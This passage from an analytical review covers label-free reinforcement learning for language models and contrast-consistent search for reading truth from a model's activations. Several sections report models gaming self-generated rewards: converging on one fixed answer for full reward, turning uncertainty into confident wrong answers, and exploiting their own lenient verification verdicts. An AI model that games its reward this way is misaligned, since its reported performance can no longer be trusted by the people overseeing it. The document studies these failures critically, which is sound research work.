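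The word counts support only part of this, because most of the drop in transitional words came while the score was improving. In Qwen2.5-3B's responses, their frequency fell from 0.007 to 0.004 in the first 20 updates, while the score rose, and then to 0.003 by update 40, while the score fell. The explanation that the first drop cured underconfidence and the second caused overconfidence would fit almost any curve unless there is a way to tell in advance how many such words a model needs. The researchers also did not restore the words to see whether accuracy recovered.

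They also found that instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse, and put this down to their lower starting entropy. To test the idea, they blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1 - r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

| Share of the instruction-tuned model ($r$) | Starting entropy | Improved with training? |
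|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or not at all |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or not at all |

The ordering fits the entropy explanation, but blending changes more than entropy. A model with a larger instruction-tuned share presumably also follows the required format better from the start, so it has less to gain from learning that format. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and the paper's counts favour the one based on format.

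He and colleagues raise a different objection, that falling entropy is a by-product of sharpening and cannot predict whether sharpening will help. They trained two base models and two fine-tuned ones with a majority-vote reward on about 17,000 problems. Both base models started with higher entropy but did worse. Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40, while Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of it, improved for a while before failing. Reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by update 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 0.8 throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. If high entropy made a model suitable for this training, the base models should have done better.

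This is a fair objection to entropy as the key factor, but it doesn't refute *No Free Lunch*. The two groups used different rewards, and one mostly explained which models gain early while the other measured which models fail late. The Qwen pair is also imperfect, because DeepSeek built its distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, not from the general model in the comparison. The Llama pair doesn't have this problem. A base model could well have the most to gain from learning the format and still have the least reliable votes afterwards, in which case both observations would be true.

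### What a convincing study would include

Researchers should give the starting model the best prompt they can find, including worked examples, and test the trained model with the same prompt, temperature, token limit and program for reading answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this matters more than the choice among most of the rewards. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reran several well-known comparisons with matched prompts, dataset versions and numbers of attempts, and found some reported gaps shrank substantially or disappeared. They also recommend reporting how often a model declines to answer, because training can turn "I don't know" into a confident guess.

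Training with a format-only reward for the same number of updates shows how much a model gains from presenting its answers properly. Training with a random reward shows the effect of the training algorithm alone, but it needs several seeds because the score from a single run can rise by chance. In *Spurious Rewards*, the majority vote beat the random reward by 5.7 points on MATH500, which is a better estimate of the vote's contribution than the 27.1-point gain over the starting score. Intuitor passed the random-reward test on Qwen2.5-3B, where random rewards badly damaged the model and self-certainty did not, but this test doesn't show how much of Intuitor's gain came from formatting.

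Finally, researchers have to run the whole comparison on more than one model family, preferably with some questions written after the models' training data ended. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that such surprising results depend on how well the model already suits the task. A second family just as strong at mathematics would therefore be a weak test, so a study should include at least one model that performs poorly on the task.

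## What happens when training continues: confident errors and collapse

Most of the early label-free runs were short, or stopped when accuracy on labelled validation problems peaked. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on three sets of mathematics problems, using 16 problems per update and 32 rollouts per problem, and tested it on AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They usually kept the learning rate constant, so a shrinking learning rate could not hold the model near its best score, as may have happened in the Intuitor experiments.

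On 12,000 MATH problems and on 919 problems from older AIME contests, peak scores matched those reached with true answers. On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 competition problems, accuracy rose about as fast as with true answers, peaked between updates 400 and 600, then fell, while the model trained with true answers kept improving slowly. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 updates at this batch size, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once. On MATH, accuracy collapsed when training continued past two passes, or about 1,500 updates.

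The peak scores were roughly double the starting scores on all three sets. That probably overstates the improvement, because Chandak and colleagues found that this study's starting scores were well below those reported elsewhere.

As accuracy fell on DAPO, the mean reward jumped, which on its own would have looked like unusually good progress. The model moved sharply away from its starting distribution and began writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer for every problem.

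*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a case in which a model gave wrong final answers although its reasoning was still sound. After 846 updates with a majority-vote reward on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose and that a wheel's maximum speed is $\tau_0/k$, but it then gave 0 as its final answer to both problems. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so they all received the full reward.

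A model can earn the maximum reward by always giving the correct answer, by giving a different wrong answer to each problem, or by giving one fixed response to everything. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the fixed response earns the maximum reward, and conclude that long training should be expected to end there. But the objective does not favour any of the three outcomes, so the explanation has to come from how training changes the model.

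### How an update reinforces an error

He et al. work this out for the majority-vote reward. They start from the usual objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. Its solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Take the current model as the reference, and let $p$ be the probability of its majority answer. Responses with that answer have $r = 1$ and the rest have $r = 0$. Before rescaling, the majority answer therefore has weight $p\,e^{1/\beta}$ and all other answers together have weight $1-p$. Dividing by the total gives

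$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

In other words, each full step multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that a wrong answer leads the right one by 0.45 to 0.35:

| Full steps | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

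The right answer started a close second, but its probability shrank by the same factor as every other losing answer's. If it had started at 0.45, the same three steps would have raised it to 0.94.

Theorem 1 in the paper extends this to repeated voting and updating on one problem. It makes two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the majority answer remains the one that won the first vote.
- **Effective learning:** each update raises that answer's probability, covering at least some minimum fraction of the distance from $p$ to $p'$.

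The probability of the first majority answer then converges to 1. Solutions that reach this answer keep their relative probabilities from the starting model, and the probabilities of all other solutions fall to 0. When the majority answer's probability is close to 1, each full step multiplies its distance from 1 by about $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is 0.37 for $\beta = 1$. Real updates take only part of a full step, so they converge more slowly.

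Rewards based on probability have a similar effect. For one-token answers and $\beta = 1$, a full step with the trajectory-level reward squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. After three steps, the answers in the table have probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. He et al. give only a proof sketch for these rewards, which excludes self-certainty because a more probable answer may not have higher self-certainty.

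If the reference were a frozen copy of the starting model rather than the current model at each step, and the majority never changed, the wrong answer in the table would rise to 0.69 and stay there. But a frozen reference gives practically no protection at the KL weights experimenters use. With $\beta = 0.005$, the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. Consistent with this, adding a KL penalty of this weight to majority-vote training delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. By default, the paper's experiments used no penalty.

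He and colleagues tested majority stability by training on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The winning answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7 and 15 per cent at the start to between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent after 50 updates. The main experiments used only eight rollouts. An answer with a share of 12.7 per cent, the starting value for one of the four problems, would be missing from eight rollouts about a third of the time, so the assumption of majority stability is much less secure in those experiments, at least in the first few updates.

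### Longer runs with five rewards

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with 64 problems per update, so one pass through the dataset took about 272 updates. They compared five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, token-level entropy, trajectory-level entropy, and the product of the token probabilities. Accuracy on AMC and AIME rose and then fell with all five, but in different ways.

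The majority vote and self-certainty degraded gradually and did not collapse within one pass. The product of probabilities made answers too short, and the two entropy rewards made them repetitive, for the reasons given earlier.

The researchers then varied four settings to see whether better tuning would prevent the decline. The number of problems per parameter update had the largest effect. With the majority vote, splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 updates caused collapse within 20 steps. When a batch is split this way, the later updates use rollouts and votes from an older version of the model.

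Training collapsed sooner when more rollouts voted on each problem. Runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 updates and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed the whole pass without collapsing. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes also make that answer more certain to win.

Majority voting became unstable at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8. At 1.2 it stayed stable for longer than at 1.0 but peaked lower. A temperature of 1.2 also delayed collapse for the two entropy rewards and the product of probabilities, but with self-certainty the model kept exploring without settling on good answers.

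When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or nearly four passes through the data. They conclude that the limit is fundamental and that engineering can only postpone collapse. This goes a little beyond their evidence, most of which comes from one small base model and one training set. They also report that self-certainty with a KL penalty was an exception among the runs that collapsed, and one of their distilled models was still stable when its training ended. But the experiments show that an early improvement is weak evidence of how a model will perform after another thousand updates.

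### Using collapse to compare models

Some models take much longer to collapse than others, so He et al. propose using this time to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning with labels. They define the Model Collapse Step as the update during majority-vote training at which reward accuracy, the share of rollouts given the correct reward, drops below 1 per cent.

Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 when trained with true answers. The time of collapse predicted this gain better than pass@k, which measures how often at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. With settings that cause collapse quickly, the seven test runs took 662 updates in total and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

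The correlation is based on only seven models. In these quick runs, three collapsed at updates 14 to 22 and the other four at updates 112 to 195. A strong correlation could therefore mostly reflect the difference between these two groups.

As defined, the measure needs ground-truth labels, because computing reward accuracy requires an answer key, although the paper also claims that it needs none. Choosing when to stop training therefore requires labels, even though the training itself doesn't use them.

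### From one problem to thousands

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems with the trajectory-level reward. They made 100 passes over each problem and tracked the answer from greedy decoding. The answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its first answer.

The outcome depended mainly on which rollout had the highest reward. If that rollout was usually correct, training could change a wrong greedy answer to the right one, but if it alternated between right and wrong, the model could lose a correct greedy answer.

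Training on one problem can also change the answers to others. As reported earlier, training on six problems with mostly wrong high-reward answers still corrected two problems outside the training set. Those two had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so its most confident rollouts on them were already usually correct. This makes them unusually favourable test cases for whether improvements spread between problems.

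Training on more problems made collapse more likely in experiments by He et al. They drew subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each for 600 updates of 32 problems, with a majority-vote reward. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model learned to earn rewards for wrong answers. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

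All these runs processed the same number of rollouts, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference. Repetition cannot explain it either, because the stable 32-problem runs went through their data 600 times. Training on the 40 problems of AMC23 was also stable, which helps explain why TTRL worked so well on small test sets.

Small training sets remained safe even when the majority votes were wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40 per cent of 64 votes. After 100 updates, none of the training pseudo-labels was correct, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC23 had improved. The model probably did not learn this mathematics from wrong answers. Shao and colleagues had found similar gains from wrong votes and traced the gains partly to changes in how the model wrote its solutions. A run on the same 32 problems with random rewards would have helped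 separate the two effects.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems causes local overfitting, so the model memorises answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The smaller divergence with 32 problems is consistent with this suggestion, but a twofold difference does not explain why one run should be stable and the other should fail.

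### Why accuracy falls below the first vote

The sharpening in Theorem 1 is too mild to explain a collapse. If every problem converges to its first majority answer, final accuracy equals the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. The model becomes confident in the wrong majority answers but keeps all the right ones.

Real collapses go much further. Once all rollouts for each problem agree, every reward is correct on problems where the majority answer is right and incorrect on the rest, so reward accuracy equals the share of problems with a right majority answer. It can drop below 1 per cent only if the majority answer changes from right to wrong on nearly all the problems where it was right at first. That contradicts majority stability, so the theorem cannot apply to the whole of these runs.

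Another experiment by He and colleagues has the same difficulty. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, set the rewards by majority vote among those rollouts, and made 1,024 updates without voting again. The majority-vote reward reached 1, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on AIME and AMC fell to zero.

The researchers present this as support for the formula. But the formula covers only the training problems, and it would preserve every correct majority answer. Something else must have ruined the model's performance on other problems, possibly the hundreds of updates on outdated rollouts. A matching run trained on true answers could have tested that explanation.

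Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the missing cause is coupling between problems. All problems share the network's parameters, and some parameter changes move every answer in the same direction, for example towards a short answer or a particular number. Every update can change a shared parameter, whereas a parameter that affects only one problem changes only when that problem comes up.

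Ding's model has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The logit of + on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem, $v$ is common to all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. With three rollouts and a majority-vote reward, the average push on a logit is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of +. The push favours whichever answer is more likely and fades as the model becomes certain.

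Suppose that half the problems favour + with probability 0.62 and the other half favour − equally strongly. The pushes are +0.058 and −0.058, so they cancel in the shared parameter. If sampling noise then shifts all the logits by 0.1 towards +, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.047. The shared parameter moves further towards +, which increases the imbalance between the pushes and causes a further shift.

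If the model favours its answers with probability 0.88 instead, the same shift changes the pushes to +0.076 and −0.084. The shared parameter then moves back and the balance returns. The behaviour switches from one case to the other at a probability of about 0.79.

Collapse is therefore a race. Training on a problem makes the model surer of its answer and eventually carries it past 0.79, where it resists the shared shift. With more problems, each one comes up less often and remains undecided for longer, which gives the shift more time to grow. Ding derives an approximate threshold for the number of problems:

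$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^\star/F(a)]}$$

Here $a$ is the size of the starting logits, $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the push at the 0.79 boundary, and $\delta$ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the shift. The formula applies to models that begin below the boundary. Doubling the coupling divides the threshold by about four. Batch size matters only through the logarithm of $\delta$.

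In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting probability of 0.62, the threshold was 536 problems. The initial majority answer was right on 80 per cent of the problems. Well below the threshold, accuracy stayed near 80 per cent, as expected if each problem were sharpened separately. Above it, the reward reached 0.999 but accuracy fell to 50 per cent, because every problem ended with the same answer. A single fixed answer would be right much less often on competition mathematics, where many answers are possible, so this mechanism could bring a language model's accuracy close to zero.

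The threshold of 536 depends on $\lambda$, which Ding chose for the simulation and nobody measured in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its closeness to the point where that model began to collapse, between 128 and 512 problems, therefore means little.

Timing gives a better, though still rough, comparison. In the four single-problem runs by He and colleagues, the leading answer's share reached 80 to 91 per cent after 20 updates. At 32 problems per update, training on each problem 20 times takes 20 updates for a set of 32 problems, 80 for 128 and 320 for 512. For 16,384 problems it would take more than 10,000 updates, but that run lasted only 600. Many answers in the larger sets would therefore remain undecided for most of training, as Ding's explanation requires.

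### Removing the shared push

Ding also tested the mechanism by intervening in a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network took six digits and predicted whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with labels, then on its own majority votes.

For one version of the network, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which made the starting answers less certain, also made collapse more common. Both results fit the theory.

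To remove the shared push, Ding ran the network once on the six digits and once with the two halves swapped, then used the difference between the outputs. A change that raises both outputs equally cancels out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias at least as strong as a problem's effect on its own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

The absence of collapse is less impressive than it looks, because swapping the inputs always reverses the answer in this design. The network therefore could not give the same answer to every possible input, even if training pushed it that way. Restoring the bias is more informative, since it brought collapse back in an otherwise identical network.

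Ding tried to predict collapse in advance by measuring the couplings in each starting network and using them to simulate its training. Across 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size, the simulation matched the usual outcome in 71 per cent of cases, slightly below the 73 per cent that predicting collapse every time would have achieved.

The simulation ranked risky runs above safe ones fairly well but underestimated how often runs would collapse. Its average predicted risk was 46 per cent, while 71 per cent of runs collapsed. In one network that should have had essentially no risk at the start, 17 of 42 runs failed. Ding attributes part of the error to couplings that change during training and acknowledges that the study tested no pretrained language model.

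Ding's simulations are also in some tension with the experiments on real language models. In the simulations, voting over more rollouts raised the threshold, from about 550 problems with three rollouts to about 1,560 with 16. In real models, He et al. found that more rollouts made collapse come sooner. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns the number of problems and the second the number of updates, but a full explanation would have to cover both.

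The coupling explanation suggests rewarding a balanced mix of answers across the batch to fix the collapse. Ding added such a bonus to one of the networks that collapsed. With a large enough bonus, the network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it had become certain of an arbitrary rule that used both answers equally often. Checking whether unrelated problems get the same answer can therefore reveal one kind of collapse without labels, but a model that gives varied answers may still have collapsed.

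### Masking errors and buying labels

Some fixes adjust the vote itself. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which looks for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. According to the survey, the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers. Consistent errors therefore remain hard to catch.

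In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage wrong pseudo-labels do. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with true answers, with majority-vote pseudo-labels, and with only the correct pseudo-labels, which they identified using an answer key. Training on all the pseudo-labels improved performance at first, then quickly caused it to collapse. Removing the wrong labels kept performance stable. In the failing runs, pseudo-label accuracy fell steadily before the collapse.

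This is strong evidence that wrong pseudo-labels are necessary for the collapse. It is also compatible with Ding's explanation. If a shared push changes the winning answer on a problem from the right one to 0, masking removes that problem from training, so the problem can't add to the push. But masking every error requires knowing the correct labels, so it isn't a practical method for training without them.

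The researchers therefore asked which labels would be worth buying. Their measure, the Corrective Advantage Gap (CAG), compares the GRPO advantages that a problem's rollouts would get from the true answer, $A$, with those from the pseudo-label, $\tilde{A}$:

$$\text{CAG} = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

It is zero when the pseudo-label is correct. For eight rollouts and a wrong pseudo-label, it works out as follows:

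| Answers among the eight rollouts | CAG |
|---|---|
| 4 winning wrong answers, 3 right, 1 other wrong | 5.33 |
| 4 winning wrong answers, 4 other wrong | 2.83 |
| 8 winning wrong answers | 0 |

In the first case, the true answer reverses the update on most rollouts and gives the model something correct to reinforce. In the second, it only stops a harmful update. In the third, it makes no difference, because all eight rollouts get the same reward as each other whichever label is used. A correct label therefore helps most while the right answer still appears among the rollouts, and it has no effect in this kind of training once every rollout gives the same wrong answer.

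Wang and colleagues compared rules for choosing which wrong pseudo-labels to correct. Correcting those with the largest CAG improved performance the most, while training still collapsed under the other rules, including random choice. Labelling randomly chosen examples may therefore do very little to prevent collapse.

CAG depends on the true answer, so a system called CARE estimates CAG before obtaining that answer. One small classifier predicts whether a pseudo-label is reliable from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and the distribution of its answers. A second estimates the CAG of the unreliable ones. CARE trains on the reliable pseudo-labels, giving less weight to the doubtful ones. Among the problems with unreliable pseudo-labels, it obtains true answers for those with the highest estimated CAG and drops the rest. It also uses these true answers to train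 the classifiers.

When CARE had true answers for 20 per cent of the training samples, it consistently beat TTRL on mathematics and logic and closed much of the gap to training with all the labels. The comparison aims to use the best checkpoint of each run, and finding that checkpoint also requires labelled test problems.

It is also unclear how much the remaining pseudo-labels contribute. In the preliminary experiments, training only on the true answers selected by CAG still produced strong gains. A user who can obtain 20 per cent of the labels might do nearly as well without the pseudo-labels.

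### Checking answers instead of counting them

For many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. argue that rewards based on such checks are better suited to long training than rewards based on confidence or agreement. A program that runs test cases or verifies a formal proof does not become less reliable as the model changes, and it can reject an answer even when all the rollouts agree on it. However, training with such a checker is no longer label-free.

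The researchers' own experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 47 from 2, 5 and 9 as 5 × 9 + 2. A solution may take many attempts to find but only one calculation to check. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. In the self-verification runs, the model wrote a solution and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct.

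Both models reached higher accuracy with self-verification than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Reward accuracy dropped around update 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5. The researchers interpret the drop as the model exploiting its own lenient verdicts. The share of truly correct solutions kept rising.

The paper is unclear about where the reward came from. It states that a ground-truth scoring function computed the reward by checking whether each expression reached the target, but elsewhere it describes the model's own verdict as the reward used in training. The second description fits the results better, since a reward from the scoring function would have been accurate throughout and made self-verification identical to the comparison run with true rewards. If the scoring function did supply the reward, the experiment provides no evidence about training without an outside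 check.

Even on the more favourable reading, the same model produced both the answers and the verdicts on them. A reward accuracy somewhat above 0.5 is not high for a yes-or-no judgement, and whether the base model improved depended on the verification prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two prompts. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved with both, from just over 60 per cent to more than 80, but it started above the base model's final score.

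## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth by consistency alone

Confidence and voting can't expose an error that a model makes every time. Another approach is to check whether a model's answers contradict each other, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this rule to develop contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small classifier to read its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a text. The aim is to find a pattern in the activations that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

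The researchers chose activations because a model trained on human text or human ratings can learn to output falsehoods, but its activations might still record whether a statement is true.

### How the probe learns

CCS needs a set of yes-or-no questions without answers. It has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, with one statement for each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
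2. Run the model on both statements and record the activations at the last token.
3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" statements and subtract the average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" statements.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each normalised activation into a probability that the statement is true.

The third step is necessary because the most obvious difference between the two statements is the last word. Without normalisation, a probe could separate them perfectly by that word and ignore the question. The difference between true and false statements remains after the subtraction if about half the questions have the answer "yes", because each group then contains both kinds. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets in this way.

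The probe computes $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$, where $\tilde{\phi}(x)$ is the normalised activation. The weights $\theta$ pick out one direction in the space of activations, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the position along that direction into a number between 0 and 1. With $p^+$ for the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ for the "No" statement, the loss for one pair is

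$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimise it. The second term, for confidence, is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero, so a probe that assigns 0 to every statement would minimise it. Both terms are zero only if one statement gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0.

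| Probe's output | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "yes" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Confident "no" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Contradictory, both true | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |
| Contradictory, both false | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |

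Burns and colleagues trained the probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which should be equal but may differ slightly.

### Which group is true?

A confident "yes" and a confident "no" have the same loss, whichever is correct, so at best CCS sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. The researchers tried both ways of labelling the groups on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. This method uses the test labels and prevents any probe from scoring below 50 per cent. Scored this way, a probe that guessed at random would average about 52 per cent on 400 test questions.

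"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also describes a way to tell, without labels, which group contains the true statements. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. The group that contains this combined claim is the false one. The paper's evaluations did not use this method, and it would not prove that the groups are about truth, because the beliefs of a fictional character can follow the same rule.

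### The original results

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. The main comparison was with zero-shot prompting, in which the model is given no examples and its prediction is the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. In a stronger version, the researchers shifted the threshold between the two answers so that each was predicted half the time. The averages below exclude the model T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

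| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Zero-shot prompting, balanced | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| Top principal component | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS beat the balanced baseline by four points, but most of that lead came from T5, where CCS was 12.7 points ahead. On the other four models, the difference ranged from −2.2 to +5.7 points.

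Other tests gave better evidence that CCS does more than recover a model's outputs. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, for example that telescopes work using beams from the eye. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered balanced zero-shot accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. However, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model more than the falsehoods did. They also applied CCS to a model whose outputs should have been nearly useless for the task. CCS classified Amazon reviews with 93.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.6 for a method based on the outputs.

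Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. The researchers applied it to the difference between the two activations in each pair, without any consistency loss, and it was only about one point less accurate than CCS. They concluded that truth is a salient feature, meaning that it is easy to find in a model. But if so, CCS's accuracy may come mostly from the contrast pairs and very little from the loss.

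### Why other features satisfy the same loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features in a language model besides truth would be consistent across negations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth at all. Their first theorem starts from any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and defines a probe by

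$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is $h(q)$.

For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question begins with "Is" and 0 if it begins with "Are". The probe then answers "yes" to "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", "yes" to "Is 2 + 2 = 4?" and "no" to "Are cats mammals?". Only one of these answers is right, but the loss is zero. A training set of 600 questions can be answered in $2^{600}$ ways, and all of them have zero loss.

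A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem deals with imperfect probes. For any probe and any desired set of answers, we can replace $p^+$ with $1 - p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^-$ wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one. This changes the sign of $p^+ + p^- - 1$, the quantity inside the consistency term, but not its square.

The original confidence term penalises calling both statements true more than calling both false, so it first needs a small correction. Farquhar and colleagues took the minimum over $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. This minimum is the same for the altered probe, which therefore has exactly the same loss as the original while giving the chosen answers.

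These theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. CCS might still find truth in practice, but only if truth is easier to find than the alternatives in a particular model's activations.

### Inserted words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues added a distracting feature to film reviews to see which feature CCS would find. They added the word "Banana" to the end of both statements in each pair for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained each type of probe with 50 random seeds.

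CCS, PCA and k-means clustering all classified the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when the words were added. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100 per cent accuracy.

This is puzzling at first, because both statements in a pair end with the same word. A probe that detected only that word would give them equal probabilities, which the consistency term penalises. The likely explanation, from the online discussion of a post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, is that the probe can respond to the combination of label and word, accepting "positive. Shed" and "negative. Banana" and rejecting the other two combinations. Normalisation doesn't remove this pattern, since half of the statements in each label group fit it.

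Truth has the same structure, because a true statement combines "positive" with a favourable review or "negative" with an unfavourable one. A stronger normalisation that removed all such combinations would therefore also remove truth.

A more realistic experiment introduced a character called Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt included her opinion of the review, assigned at random. The unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was favourable. This happened with Chinchilla and T5 after a single mention of her opinion, but a similar effect appeared with an instruction-tuned version of T5 only after several repetitions.

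These results do not prove that the probes read a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could instead detect whether the word in her opinion matches the final label. But a classifier trained with labels still worked well in all of their experiments, so the activations contained the information needed for the right answer, and the unsupervised methods picked out something else.

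In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, although the probes did well on other topics. Simple word matching can't explain this, because Alice did not state an opinion on the question being tested. However, PCA and k-means mostly gave correct answers, and all the methods remained accurate on the instruction-tuned T5.

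Even ordinary changes to a prompt affected the results. On TruthfulQA, an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths improved the accuracy of the unsupervised methods on Chinchilla. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such an instruction. This criticism is not quite fair to CCS, because Burns and colleagues expected it to work only if the model actively evaluates whether a statement is true, and the instruction may encourage the model to do so. But a user without labels couldn't tell which prompt to trust.

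### Could truth still be the strongest feature?

A defender of CCS can accept both theorems and reply that truth is usually the feature a model represents most strongly. Inserted words are artificial, and CCS often works on ordinary datasets. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task often transferred to others with different labels, and that a single contrast pair was sometimes enough to train a good probe. The instruction-tuned T5 was also resistant to distractions, which suggests that some kinds of training make truth more prominent relative to them.

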